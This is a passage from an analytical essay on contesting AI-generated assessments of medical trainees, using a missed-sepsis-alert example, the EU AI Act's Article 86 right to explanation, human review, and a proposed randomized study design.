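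The finding that people often miss plausible errors probably applies at least as strongly to trainees as to clinicians, because the least experienced readers in the mammogram experiment were the easiest to mislead.

### What a challenge costs

The doctor treating a patient can withhold antibiotics even if the alert stays on the screen, but a trainee can't override his own mark. He has to persuade someone else to change it, who may be the supervisor who writes his next report. His position is closer to a ward nurse's, who has to persuade a doctor, but most of the experiments on wrong advice tested physicians.

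Sykes and Khan raise two further concerns, though neither is a finding. An early "at risk" label from software could damage a trainee's confidence, relationship with supervisors and career. Programmes might also use recordings made for teaching to punish trainees or hold them back. This could deter a trainee from using a video to contest a score, because the assessors might then watch the rest of it.

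In other ways, a trainee's challenge is easier to accommodate. A formal appeal is far too slow for a sepsis alert, but it suits a decision about progression quite well because no patient is getting sicker while a panel considers a mark. A supervisor may also know the trainee well enough to judge the explanation. In *If AI can 'reflect,' what are we assessing?* (2026), Raisha Nurani, who trains general practitioners in the UK, argues that trainers learn how a trainee thinks mainly from conversations, such as debriefs after difficult consultations. However, the trainee may be most afraid to annoy the supervisor who is best placed to understand the objection.

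Evidence about what discourages clinicians from disagreeing is only a rough guide to what discourages trainees. Fear of a senior colleague probably matters more for trainees, and lack of time probably matters less.

### An identity that is still forming

Students reported more identity threat than clinicians in both the Tübingen and Sherlock surveys, which suggests that AI assessment might threaten trainees more than AI advice threatens consultants. Nguyen and colleagues worry that if AI feedback seems more objective than human judgement, learners may come to see their teachers' coaching as secondary, or feel monitored by systems they can't question.

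Trainees might, on the other hand, find a low score less threatening than consultants do, because they are used to assessment. A beginner already knows that he has more to learn, and a low score can confirm it, while a consultant might take the same score to mean that she is no longer good at her job.

The existing studies can't show whether AI assessment threatens trainees' identity more or less than AI advice threatens clinicians', partly because of what they measured. The threat scale in the Kiel experiment was mostly about losing control over clinical decisions. Trainees never had control over their marks, so they could score low on that scale even if an AI's verdict had badly shaken their belief that they would make good doctors. The Tübingen scale includes confidence in one's clinical skills and would suit trainees better, but the researchers asked about AI in medicine generally rather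 than AI assessment.

### A low score for not acting on the alert

The sepsis case can be adapted to show what a trainee would have to argue. Suppose the hospital has software that reads patient records and scores how trainees respond to deteriorating patients. The morning after the alert, the junior doctor gets 2 out of 10, with the comment that he gave no antibiotics within an hour.

| What he could contest | His argument | Context he would need to add |
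|---|---|---|
| The facts | He did respond, but the software counts only prescriptions | His note, his visit at ten and the nurse's account |
| The standard | Antibiotics are not the only good response to a 22% risk | How she looked that evening, and the harm unnecessary antibiotics do |
| The alert | The sepsis model may overestimate risk after surgery | The ward's own record of how often its alerts are right |
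| Responsibility | The surgeon advised him to wait | A conversation that nobody wrote down |
| The comparison | The software compared him with trainees on medical wards | The type of ward and the number of patients he was covering |
| The use of the score | His programme told him it was only for coaching | The programme's written policy |

The marking standard is probably the worst defect. If 100 patients had a well-calibrated sepsis score of 22%, a doctor who gave them all antibiotics would get full marks. A doctor with perfect foresight would lose marks 78 times for treating only the 22 who were going to develop sepsis.

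An explanation of the score would help him find this problem if it included the rule about antibiotics, but it would help much less with the alert itself. The scoring software treats the alert as the correct answer, so any error in the sepsis model becomes an error in his assessment. To challenge the alert, he would need data on other patients, which a trainee may have no right to see.

The junior doctor's self-interest also changes how people hear the context he adds. The nurse had no mark at stake when she mentioned that the patient had walked to the bathroom. If the junior doctor mentions it in his appeal, he has an obvious reason to emphasise it, so the panel may want the nurse to confirm it.

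The panel will probably also know what happened to the woman. His reasons may sound like excuses if she had a leak and like good judgement if she stayed well. Before learning the outcome, a fair reviewer would assess what he knew at six o'clock.

Even if the junior doctor never appeals his score, it could change how he treats the next patient. Nguyen and colleagues warn that learners may start to optimise for what an AI measures instead of what clinical competence requires. He can protect his marks by prescribing antibiotics every time the alert goes off. The hospital would then see him agreeing with the alert more often and might wrongly conclude that he had learned to trust it.

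### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI. The European Commission's page *Article 86*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, limits this right to decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must believe the effect harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation that used the AI to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

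Annex III includes AI intended "to evaluate learning outcomes" in educational and vocational training institutions at all levels (quoted in Media and Learning, 2026). A trainee held back because of an AI score could therefore have a right to an explanation, but might first have to show that a hospital training programme counts as such an institution.

Medical devices, however, usually count as high-risk because of Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, refers to the medical device rules as part of that annex. Article 86 does not cover a system that is high-risk only because of Annex I. According to the amendments, a product can fall under both annexes, so the Article 86 right may still apply to some clinical software.

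| | AI that scores the trainee | Sepsis alert regulated as a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant annex | Annex III | Annex I |
| Person the decision affects | The trainee | The patient |
| Explanation under Article 86 | Yes, if the decision affects him seriously enough | No, unless Annex III also covers the system |
| Review or appeal under Article 86 | No | No |
| Main high-risk duties apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

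The junior doctor could therefore have a right to an explanation of the mark he got for ignoring the alert, but not of the alert itself. The patient would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR. The GDPR also matters for the trainee, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR's right to an explanation takes precedence.

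Whether an assessment is formative or summative affects its legal status, but so does how the results are used. The European Commission's page of examples, *Education and vocational training*, classes AI grading as high-risk if it counts towards a final evaluation. It also classes a learning assistant that gives formative feedback as high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide grades, but not a pronunciation tool if only learners use its feedback. By the same reasoning, a surgical simulator that coaches a trainee in private would probably fall outside Annex III, but could fall within it if the programme used its reports to decide who progresses.

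This distinction is sensible but doesn't quite fit the law's wording. Annex III covers evaluations of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", which seems to describe formative assessment. The Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were also still a draft in May 2026, according to *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

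It is unclear when trainees can start using the right. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not postpone Article 86, but they did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. An organisation could therefore argue that no system falls under the article until December 2027. Older software may be exempt for longer because, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which could matter for state hospitals and universities.

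### Human review and appeal

An explanation might show the junior doctor that the software counted only prescriptions, but Article 86 would not oblige anyone to reconsider his score. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants more from Article 86, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. This is close to the standard that Ploug and Holm derived from the GDPR.

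Trainees may get a review through other laws or their programme's own appeal rules. Nguyen and colleagues' recommendations on human review and appeals don't bind any medical school or examining body. Neither does their advice that educators compare patterns found by AI with workplace observations, practical exams and the learner's own explanation.

The quality of the review matters as much as the right to one. A reviewer who sees the 2 out of 10 may be drawn towards it, as the radiologists were towards the suggested mammogram ratings, so it would be better for her to assess the case before seeing the score. She should also talk to the trainee. Nurani found an AI tool that could turn a brief clinical scenario into a polished reflection for a trainee's portfolio. Similar software could easily write a persuasive appeal, so a conversation would be better evidence of how he reasoned that evening.

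### A study that would test the analogy

Researchers could test much of this directly by having trainees manage a series of simulated patients while software scores their performance. Experts who had not seen the scores would rate recordings of the sessions to establish which scores were right. The researchers would also deliberately make some scores too low and others too high.

They would randomly assign each trainee to one version of three conditions, which makes eight groups:

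- **Explanation:** the trainee sees either the score alone or the score with the reasons for it.
- **Channel:** the trainee either can't have the score changed or can send an objection to a reviewer who must reply and has the power to change it.
- **Stakes:** the score is either for coaching only or counts towards progression.

During the same simulations, every trainee would also receive AI advice about the patients, some of it wrong. Researchers could then compare how often the same person rejects wrong advice with how often they challenge a wrong score, to see whether trainees respond to assessment as they do to clinical advice.

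The main outcome would be the percentage of wrong scores that trainees challenge, alongside the percentage of right scores they challenge. The researchers should count undeserved high scores separately, since trainees probably won't challenge most of those. They should also record whether the reviewer reached the right answer, and measure trust and identity threat with questions about competence as well as control. A few months later, they would test the trainees on new cases without AI, because a trainee could become good at winning appeals without getting better at recognising sepsis.

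If a real channel led to more correct challenges at both low and high stakes, with little increase in incorrect ones, that would support using contestability in summative as well as formative assessment. If it worked only for coaching, perhaps because trainees were afraid to challenge scores that counted, good results from low-stakes studies would not reliably predict how it would work in progression decisions.

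The high-stakes groups pose an ethical problem because a planted error could damage a trainee's career. The researchers would have to correct every score before it counted, and explain the errors and corrections to trainees afterwards. A smaller stake, such as a certificate, would be easier to justify but less like a real progression decision.

About 200 trainees would give the study 80% power to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations on trust from any one condition, because each test would compare one half of the sample with the other. Detecting a difference of that size between the channel's effects under formative and summative stakes would take nearly 800 trainees for the same power, so several training programmes would probably have to run the study together.
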